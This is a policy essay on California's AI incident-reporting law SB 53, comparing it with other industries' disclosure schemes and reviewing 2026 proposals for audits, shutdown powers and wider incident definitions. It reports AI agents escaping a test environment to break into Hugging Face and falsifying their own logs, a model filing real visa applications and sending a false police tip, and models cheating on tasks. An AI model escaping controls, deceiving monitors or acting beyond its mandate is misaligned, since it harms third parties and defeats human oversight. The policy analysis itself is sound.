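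Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that few systems are intended both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them, because the two aims require opposite designs. People are more candid when they do not expect punishment, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish wrongdoing. Aviation therefore has separate channels, and the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

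Using many channels also gives a fuller picture. One study that Wei and Heim cited estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and some added details about incidents the FAA already knew of. California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, but members of the public will rarely see what happens inside an AI company.

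Aviation regulators have also failed to act on good data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, then reviewed existing records for the airport. It counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data before the crash but closed the dangerous helicopter route only afterwards.

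### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. They have in mind the forms people receive when they take out a mortgage, agree to surgery or install software. For such a form to help, lawmakers must ask for the right information, the company must provide it clearly, and the customer must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If each of these five steps worked 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 17 percent of the time.

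Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the real record is worse, because many people find the decisions tedious and do not want to study them. Each new form also competes with all the others. They think simplifying a form doesn't help much, because the underlying choice is still complicated.

Other studies have found that disclosure can change what companies do even if few customers study it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) found that larger water suppliers' violations of drinking-water standards fell by 30 to 44 percent after Massachusetts made them mail customers a yearly quality report. A famous result about restaurants has held up less well. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after restaurants in Los Angeles had to display hygiene grades. When Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data, they attributed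 the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument concerns consumers, and it applies less to regulators. A person may choose a mortgage two or three times in a lifetime, while an official at Cal OES or the EU's AI Office reads about AI risk as part of the job. The official can compare companies, learn from earlier reports and ask an expert about anything unclear. Ordinary ChatGPT users aren't expected to read a safety framework before using it.

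But a regulator can be overloaded too, and California plans to give Cal OES only two people for this work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also make a political argument that applies no matter who reads the disclosures. They think legislators like disclosure mandates because these cost the government little, provoke less opposition than real restrictions and let everyone feel that something has been done.

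### Where information led to action

| | Trigger for a report | Volume | What followed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated vehicles** | A crash above a set severity | 522 crashes in roughly the first ten months | Investigations and recalls; driving tests planned | Months for some recalls; up to 7.5 years for driving standards |
| **Toxic releases** | Yearly, above a set quantity of a chemical | About 20,000 factories | Law covering 189 air pollutants | 4 years |
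| **Greenhouse gases** | Yearly, generally above 25,000 metric tons | About 8,200 emitters | Methane charge, later postponed | 13 years |
| **Nanomaterials** | None; voluntary | About a dozen submissions in Britain; 29 US companies in the first year | Compulsory reporting in the US | 9 years |
| **Aviation near misses** | Anything a worker thinks unsafe; voluntary | About 100,000 reports in a busy year | Alerts and corrections under existing rules | Continuous |

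Reports led to action fastest when a regulator could already act on them. NHTSA could seek a recall without a new law, and the FAA can change a flight procedure itself. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing agencies could similarly deal with some of the AI risks that a reporting system uncovers. But Cal OES cannot recall a model or stop a test, so any response to an alarming report would have to come from the Attorney General, who can enforce only existing law, or the Legislature, which would have to pass a new one.

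Where new legislation was necessary, a simple number and a bill already under discussion helped. The figure of 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals was easy to understand, and newspapers could rank the factories in their area. AI incident reports have no common unit, and newspapers could not use an anonymised summary to rank companies.

Independent information mattered in nearly every case. Air monitoring cast doubt on the toxic-release figures, scientists found the missing methane, and news reports drew NHTSA's attention to the school bus incident. If the regulators had relied on companies alone, they would have been misled or known less. The nanomaterials schemes, which had no independent check, produced the least.

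These are only five cases, and people remember them partly because they were unusually successful or unsuccessful. We also cannot know what Congress would have done about air pollution without the inventory.

AI differs from these industries in ways that mostly make learning from incidents harder. Thousands of factories and millions of car journeys produce enough events for regulators to see patterns, while only a few companies develop frontier models. Car crashes are frequent and usually kill few people, so regulators can learn from early ones to prevent later ones, but the AI disasters that worry legislators most might happen only once. Police and insurers can also examine a damaged car, whereas some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own activity logs.

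AI also changes faster. The Toxics Release Inventory led to a new law in about four years, and the chemicals changed little in that time. At that speed, California would pass substantive rules in late 2029, based partly on reports about models that developers had replaced years earlier.

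## Do information-first laws lead to substantive rules or postpone them?

California's reporting law, SB 53, has so far led to proposals for substantive rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-November Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was recommending mandatory safety standards, outside testing and a state power to shut models down.

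### The argument that gathering evidence postpones rules

The AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that legislators who insist on strong evidence will tend to neglect risks that have no precedent or take years to appear, in favor of those that are easy to document. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to study and publish. Fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, like the cigarette companies before them, used calls for more research to put off regulation.

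A legislature can also get stuck if it won't regulate without evidence, because without regulation companies don't have to produce any. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI policy should first aim to bring out evidence, and they list 15 measures for doing so. SB 53 includes some of them, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but lacks others, such as independent risk assessments. Their argument therefore counts against the 2024 veto more than against SB 53.

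Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, is more sceptical of disclosure. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and in later work with co-authors, Hartzog called transparency a half measure. People who learn that a company is doing something harmful often have no power to stop it, and companies can turn procedural duties into box-ticking. Hartzog wants lawmakers to ban some practices outright and to hold companies responsible for how they design their products. Hartzog considers audits and risk assessments half measures too, so the criticism would also apply to much of SB 1047, though not to its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

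A weak law might delay strict rules for longer than no law would, because it gives politicians an answer to their critics. When Mission Local asked about the veto in September 2026, Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the question "ignores that the Governor signed subsequent legislation". A narrow definition of a reportable incident can have a similar effect. When Cal OES testified that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, it was probably giving a plain legal answer, but a busy legislator could easily have taken it to mean that the breach was not serious.

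Meanwhile, as the companies grow, more businesses come to depend on their models, and the companies have more money to spend on lobbying. A rule that was politically possible in 2024 may therefore be much harder to pass in 2028. Reporting requirements do not slow this process, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Did the veto cost two years?

A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up California's AI policy by about two years, and the dates roughly support this. SB 1047's incident reporting would have begun in January 2025, a year before SB 53's, and its yearly audits would have begun in 2026. The state now has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying outside verifiers. Even if the Legislature acts quickly, developers are unlikely to face compulsory checks by those verifiers before the second half of 2027, at least a year and a half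 after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

It is harder to say what California would have gained in that time. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting by itself without a user's request, and it did not require anyone to have been hurt. The escaped agents seem to fit both descriptions. But the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that, much as it could dispute whether the breach meets the conditions of SB 53's deception category.

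The bill might not have prevented the breach either. Its main safety duties concerned mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test in a closed environment posed no unreasonable risk of either. An auditor might have noticed that the environment was insecure, or only confirmed that OpenAI was following its own protocol. The two-year estimate also depends on the law surviving any challenge in court or in Congress.

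### What the Legislature removed from SB 53

SB 53 was stronger in mid-2025 than when Newsom signed it. An Assembly committee passed an earlier version 10–0 in July. Amendments then removed several provisions in response to opponents, but the main industry groups still opposed the bill.

One of these provisions would have required large developers to undergo independent audits from 2030. Removing it made no difference in 2026, since the first audit was still years away. But it left California with no deadline for independent checks of what companies published. If the state later wanted to require audits, supporters would have to argue for them again.

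The amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer. The Attorney General could have used this power to cover a company that was building dangerous models on less than $500 million in revenue. The power apparently did not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Attorney General could not have used it to make OpenAI report the Hugging Face breach.

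Limiting some categories of incident to cases of actual harm probably did more damage to the state's ability to learn than the other change. It made reports rarer and later, and it is the change the state is now trying to reverse.

The loss of rulemaking power matters most when something unexpected happens. OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July 2026, and the Assembly held its hearing on 10 August, three weeks before the legislative session ended. That left very little time to amend SB 53, and the next Legislature would not meet until December. An agency with the power to revise the definitions could have proposed an emergency regulation in the meantime. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that California's early choices about the law will shape how the state manages AI risks "for years to come", so mistakes that only the Legislature can correct are worrying.

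### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to do so, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A year earlier it had lobbied against the bill.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, the period in which its own models had escaped. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity at every stage of development. These would be substantive rules that go beyond better reporting.

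However, it defined a serious incident narrowly, as model conduct capable of getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, but the takeover of the German wiki probably would not, because anyone could edit the site, and neither would an agent breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

The request may also have suited OpenAI commercially. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. A law imposing the same safeguards on everyone would remove OpenAI's disadvantage from adopting them and might even give it an advantage over smaller rivals.

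Whatever its motives, OpenAI has made it harder for the industry to argue that SB 53 is already strict enough. But its request followed a breach that it had disclosed voluntarily, so the reporting requirement deserves little credit for changing its position.

### The September laws and executive order

In September Newsom signed SB 813, a bill from early 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney. It lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Newsom also signed AB 1405, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to create a state registry of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. The two laws should help California develop an AI auditing profession, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

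The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, speeds up this work. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria for verification organisations, and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for what appears to be the auditor registry. It also told the agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

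- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having independent verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

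The order binds state agencies and places no duty on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order does not yet require a shutoff. A governor cannot rewrite SB 53 by executive order, so each of the four changes would need a new law.

Five days later Newsom named four outside experts to advise the agency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

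### The November plans

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations go further than the order did. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) explains that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and prepare verified plans to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

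The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state could impose one once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaigners want a cap now because they think it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

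This proposal is closer to a real option than SB 53. Under SB 53, evidence of danger reaches an office with no power to act on it, and the Legislature then has to start from the beginning. With a standby power, the state would decide in advance what it could do and roughly when, and would then only need to determine whether the condition had been met. The campaigners' objection still applies if the evidence arrives too late or officials hesitate to use the power.

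Several of the recommendations bring back parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, mid-2025 version | SB 53 as enacted | November 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside checks** | Yearly audits from 2026 | Audits from 2030 | None | Independent testing at every stage |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut a model down | None | None | Verified shutdown plans; state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
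| **Incident reports** | 72 hours; no injury needed | 15 days | 15 days; three of four categories need actual harm | More incidents reportable |
| **Updating the law** | State board approves yearly changes to the models covered | Attorney General can update who counts as a large developer | Legislature only | State sets baseline standards |
| **Limits on models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None | None | Baseline standards; standby power to cap self-improvement |

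These recommendations can't bind a developer without legislation. Newsom considered calling a special session of the Legislature before he leaves office in January 2027. In late November he said, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly agreed.

On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that legislators had yet to pass. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report, according to Wolffe (2026) in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. Newsom did not name them, but State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

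The decision now rests mainly with the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, and a Legislature that takes office on 7 December. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". These are firm commitments for a politician, but SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the Legislature after a unanimous committee vote, and the new bills could be weakened in the same way.

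### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta acted before any new rules were in place. In August he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on 16 November, two days before Newsom released the recommendations, he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions.

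If the state wins under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The order would work like a substantive rule that a judge wrote for one company based on one set of facts. Other developers might follow it to avoid being sued.

The suit weakens the claim that California gave up its ability to act when it settled for disclosure. The state still had its general laws, and it used them within four months. But those laws apply mainly after something has gone wrong, and cases can take many years. Santa Clara County began a public nuisance case against lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the companies settled it in 2019 for $305 million. If the OpenAI case took a quarter as long, developers would have replaced the models in question several times before it ended.

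### Audits outside California

Illinois has gone beyond disclosure by requiring yearly audits from January 2028, two years before the audit provision that California dropped would have taken effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, but the Illinois legislature normally finishes its regular session in May. Legislators had therefore almost certainly agreed on the audits before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and they did not wait for a year of evidence from California's law.

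California will benefit from the audits, even though they will not set a minimum level of safety, because its officials can read the published summaries and redacted reports for free.

At the federal level, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

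If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but they will have chosen those auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord could still produce useful experience in auditing AI developers, which the states could draw on when they write their own rules. It could also become an argument against those rules, because companies can now say they already have auditors. Newsom responded that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

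### What caused the change in California?

The incidents themselves seem to have done more than SB 53 to change California's policy. Newsom justifies the executive order by citing revelations that AI agents had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and that people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI. He mentions nothing that a developer reported under SB 53. Wolffe describes growing public fear of AI companies, and commentators widely expect Newsom to run for president in 2028, so Newsom also had political reasons to act.

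SB 53 may still have made the response faster. Because Cal OES was responsible for incident reports, the Assembly had an official to question less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The official could tell legislators that the law did not cover the breach, which gave them a specific fault to correct. Without SB 53, they would have had to decide what an AI incident was and who should be told about it before discussing whether this breach should have been reported.

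The executive order relies heavily on SB 53. Its proposals on embedded auditors, verified documents and incident reports all use categories or filings that the law created, and OpenAI framed its request as an amendment to it. Newsom's first group of experts took about nine months to produce its final report in 2025, while the second group had its advice ready in two. The second group was probably faster partly because it could build on the first group's work and on a law already in force, although the incidents had also made its task more urgent.

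On the other hand, legislators could have taken much of this from SB 1047, which already contained definitions, audits and a shutdown requirement. A careful reader of SB 53 could also have seen in 2025, without the evidence of a cyberattack, that an incident category requiring death or injury would miss an escape in which nobody was hurt.

A rough comparison with other governments suggests that an existing law helps. The European Union, which had a law and an agency with strong powers, was formally demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic by October. Congress had no comparable law to amend and has not passed one since. But Australia had no equivalent of SB 53 either, and its government still began planning stricter rules after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Political differences between these governments could explain as much as their laws do.

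SB 53 may also have helped California build expertise, though the companies are competing for the same people. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement the law, has moved to Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 study for Newsom, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie study's advisers, is at OpenAI.

### Two readings of the same events

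Supporters of learning first can point to Newsom. In 2024 he wanted empirical evidence before he would accept strict rules. Two years later, after seeing AI agents attack real organisations, he recommended audits and shutdown powers that he had previously vetoed. His change of position is much better evidence of learning than Wiener's criticism of the veto. The plans also differ from SB 1047 in ways that reflect experience. They would apply baseline standards to all developers, which answers Newsom's old complaint that the bill ignored smaller models, and they deal directly with self-improving AI and with loss of control that causes no injury.

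On this reading, California avoided locking in a law that might have covered the wrong companies and now has broader support for a better one. The governor, the governor-elect and a leading developer all want changes that the industry fought in 2024. Strict rules that passed over strong opposition might have been poorly enforced or quickly repealed.

Those who think these laws only postpone substantive rules can answer that California has spent two years returning to ideas it already had. Wiener's bill included provisions for outside audits, shutdown and reporting of incidents that caused no injuries, and its supporters had warned about models escaping human control. The state took that warning seriously only after a company suffered an attack. Fortunately, the first widely known attack did limited damage, but a policy that depends on small disasters coming before large ones could fail badly.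 California's approach has still not produced any safety standard that a developer must meet.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions: Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the later passage of SB 53. After the veto, Wiener could not pass the same bill without changing Newsom's mind or finding a two-thirds majority to override him, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law. Compared with that, SB 53 looks like a modest help. The postponement argument is much stronger against the veto, which Newsom justified partly by the need for more evidence.

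The learning argument also has a weakness. The information that changed Newsom's decision came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, researchers and journalists. As far as the public record shows, he would have had the same information if SB 53 had never passed. The events therefore support the idea that governments can learn before they regulate, but they offer little evidence that governments learned much from this particular reporting duty.

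### Federal preemption

California could also lose the power to pass substantive rules through federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. A state legislature that postpones substantive rules is assuming that Congress will still let it pass them later.

The House of Representatives and the president have both tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and telling officials to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt them. An executive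 order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law.

In early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general preemption law for AI, and SB 53 remained in force. New York was registering developers under its own act in preparation for January. But the administration still preferred a single national approach, and with the accord it could offer a voluntary one in place of state rules.

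The effect of a federal law on California would depend on which state laws it overrode. If Congress overrode reporting laws as well as safety rules, the state would lose both its information and its power to act. If Congress stopped states from regulating how companies develop models but left disclosure laws in place, California would keep receiving reports but could do little more than forward them to Washington. Newsom has asked instead for federal rules that set a minimum states could exceed.

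The risk of preemption reduces the value of learning first. In the worked example, the reports were worth 11.6 units because they let the legislature act on a warning. A one-in-four chance that Congress would remove the legislature's power before the legislature could act would reduce that value to 8.7. The loss would be larger if Congress were more likely to intervene just as a state prepared strict rules, which is when companies would lobby hardest.

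A federal law could cancel California's rules even after they had taken effect and companies had paid to comply with them. Acting before Congress does would protect the state only if Congress exempted existing laws or became reluctant to repeal protections that people had come to value.

Strict state rules could also make federal preemption more likely. Companies complain about having to follow a different law in every state, but the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar, which weakens that complaint. A California cap on self-improving AI would strengthen it again, because a developer could hardly obey the cap in one state and ignore it elsewhere. Some opponents of SB 1047 would welcome federal control for reasons unrelated to protecting the industry. Representative Ro Khanna, who joined other members of Congress in urging Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local after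 the Hugging Face breach that he did not regret doing so, because "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". Khanna wants a federal institute that can regulate how companies train their models, but Congress has not created one.

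## How can a reporting law be built so that its information is used?

In his September order, Newsom asked for a wider definition of a reportable incident. That would bring in more reports, but they would need enough detail to be useful, and officials would have to check them and pass them to people who could act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) responded to the order with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, which proposes changes to SB 53 at nearly all of these steps.

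### Choosing a trigger

A law can require a report when harm reaches a set level, a specified event occurs, an accident nearly happens, or the developer thinks something important has happened.

A harm threshold burdens companies the least, because few events reach it and nobody needs technical knowledge to recognise a death. Compulsory systems in other industries mostly use one. Wei and Heim cite hospitals, which must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines, which must report certain accidents and collisions. But people usually hear about a disaster anyway, so, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a law limited to massive damage or loss of life gives a government little new information.

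SB 53's deception category does not require harm, but the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the developer has to judge its significance before having any duty to report. If a developer found that an agent had left its test environment, it would need to know how the agent got out, whether it could do so again, and whether models already on sale could do the same. The state would want a report to answer the same questions. Finding the answers might take weeks, and in the meantime the company's lawyers could say in good faith that they had not yet identified a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting should produce this information, so a law should not require a company to have it first.

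LawAI would instead use events that a developer can observe:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their modification or theft;
- a model getting past its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

The developer would have to report each of these even if it caused no harm. LawAI would also lower the harm threshold to a single death or serious injury, if a model materially contributed to it through one of the dangers the law already lists, such as a biological weapon, or through automated AI research.

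### One category in two versions

The deception category currently has three conditions: the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A version based on an observable event might read:

> A developer must report any case in which one of its models disables, bypasses or gives false information to a control or monitoring system, whether or not this causes harm. The developer need not report a case that occurs in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, unless the model affects a system outside the test.

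With this wording, a developer would not have to decide whether a model had meant to deceive anyone or what the incident implied about future catastrophes. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach once it found that its agents had obtained the internet access it meant to deny them. The falsified activity logs would have been a second reason to report it. This wording might also be easier to defend under the First Amendment, because it mostly requires developers to report facts.

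A reporting law could produce far too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If agents evade minor restrictions every day, a developer might have to report thousands of trivial cases, such as an agent opening an off-limits folder. The law could require prompt reports only when a model reached an outside system or hid what it had done, and quarterly totals of all other cases.

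The word "control" is also ambiguous. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, and looked for the real one when the practice copy failed to load. The model may not have bypassed any technical barrier, so a rule about getting past controls might not apply.

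That month, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a broader definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so the definition probably covers the visa applications. It excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. But a developer still has to decide what is "significant" and which policies were implicit, so the definition requires some of the judgment that basing reports on observable events is meant to avoid.

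Companies have taken advantage of unclear reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that had to give NHTSA documents about safety defects but responded with misleading language and denied that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem. Some state laws also exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notification, so companies did not report thefts in which the hacker had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

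### Near misses and the developer's own judgment

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Those numbers would also be a problem for a small office. If AI followed the highest estimate, ten harmful incidents a year would come with 3,000 near misses. Two Cal OES employees, each working 1,800 hours a year, would have a little over an hour for each near miss if they did nothing else. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early. An office could, for example, read every report that involved an outside victim and just count the minor ones unless the same failure kept recurring.

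GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends making near-miss reports compulsory, and LawAI agrees. Most industries keep these reports voluntary. Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

LawAI would add a catch-all for any other incident that, in the developer's opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This also depends on judgment, but the developer would have to report only what it actually believed was important, so it would not risk a penalty for failing to predict what a court would later decide. But a company could tell its staff not to write such opinions down. A catch-all therefore works better as an addition to a list of events than as a replacement for one.

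The table applies the four triggers to some real and hypothetical events.

| Event | Harm threshold | Observable event | Near miss | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and break into another company; nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Not needed | Probably |
| A hacker copies the weights of an unreleased model | No | Yes | Not needed | Probably |
| A model files visa applications on a live website | No | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Possibly | Depends on the company |
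| A monitor stops an agent just before it leaves its test environment | No | Only if the agent got past an earlier control | Yes | Depends on the company |

LawAI would also remove the computing threshold for the model involved in an incident, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models (large general-purpose models), including those still in training.

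Even this would leave out people who run freely available models on their own computers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy to each machine it spreads to. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this work in arguing for independent incident reporting that does not rely on the leading developers.

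### What a report should contain

A developer that has just discovered an escape needs to stop the agents before it writes a long report. Wei and Heim suggest a phased reporting duty for severe incidents, with a first notice soon after discovery and details later. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a simple notice when fuller reporting would interfere with the response. SB 53 already requires a short first report but does not require a second.

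Arnold and Llerena list many questions for a second report. What instructions and incentives did the developer give the model? Which safeguards used on its public products had the developer switched off? How much work did it take to regain control? When does the developer plan to restart testing, and what will it change before then? Answers to the first two would help an official judge whether the same thing could happen with a model on sale.

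They also suggest requiring less detail when the trigger is broader. A law can reasonably require a one-page notice for many kinds of event but should keep long, expensive reports for a few serious ones. This would answer part of the objection to a wider definition, since opponents often have the cost of a full investigation in mind.

A company can answer detailed questions only if it kept the evidence. LawAI would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, and a duty to preserve records does not help if nobody made them. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. It also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped the maintainers of RubyGems. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, which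 is sensible because agents have falsified their own logs.

### A duty to look

Because a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for incidents, LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have met SB 53's deadline more than two months after the model sent it.

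What counts as "reasonable" detection would be open to argument. An auditor could test a developer's detection by staging a harmless escape and timing how long the developer took to notice.

For the same reason, LawAI would replace SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk with compulsory quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. A developer would have to disclose any finding that a model had reached, or probably would reach, a dangerous capability, and tell Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level it last reported. Companies could no longer do fewer assessments to limit what the state learned. But these reports would require the kind of predictions and opinions that courts have been reluctant to let California compel, so requiring them would be legally riskier than requiring a list of events.

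### Who checks the report

California currently has three ways to check a company's account of an incident. It can rely on researchers the company invites, wait for the Attorney General to investigate a possible breach of the law, or read what others publish. Invited researchers see only what the company allows, and the Attorney General looks for wrongdoing, which may not be the most important cause of the incident.

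LawAI would give Cal OES its own powers to demand records and testimony, tell a developer to investigate particular questions, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish the results. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is one model. Wei and Heim think companies have cooperated more with the board because it has no regulatory power, is independent of politics and lets outside experts take part. Companies also join its investigations to learn what it finds.

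Investigating AI incidents would require people who can read agent logs and understand how a developer trains its models, and such people are scarce and expensive. Cal OES could hire outside experts for each investigation, as LawAI suggests, but many of them already work for the developers or depend on them for access. If the Legislature granted investigative powers without funding their use, companies would have to prepare for investigations that rarely took place.

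### Protecting companies that report

A candid report may describe which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not make them hand over the reports.

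Confidentiality is the mildest protection. SB 53's public-records exemption prevents journalists and competitors from getting reports through records requests, but by itself it would not stop a plaintiff from asking a court for the company's copy.

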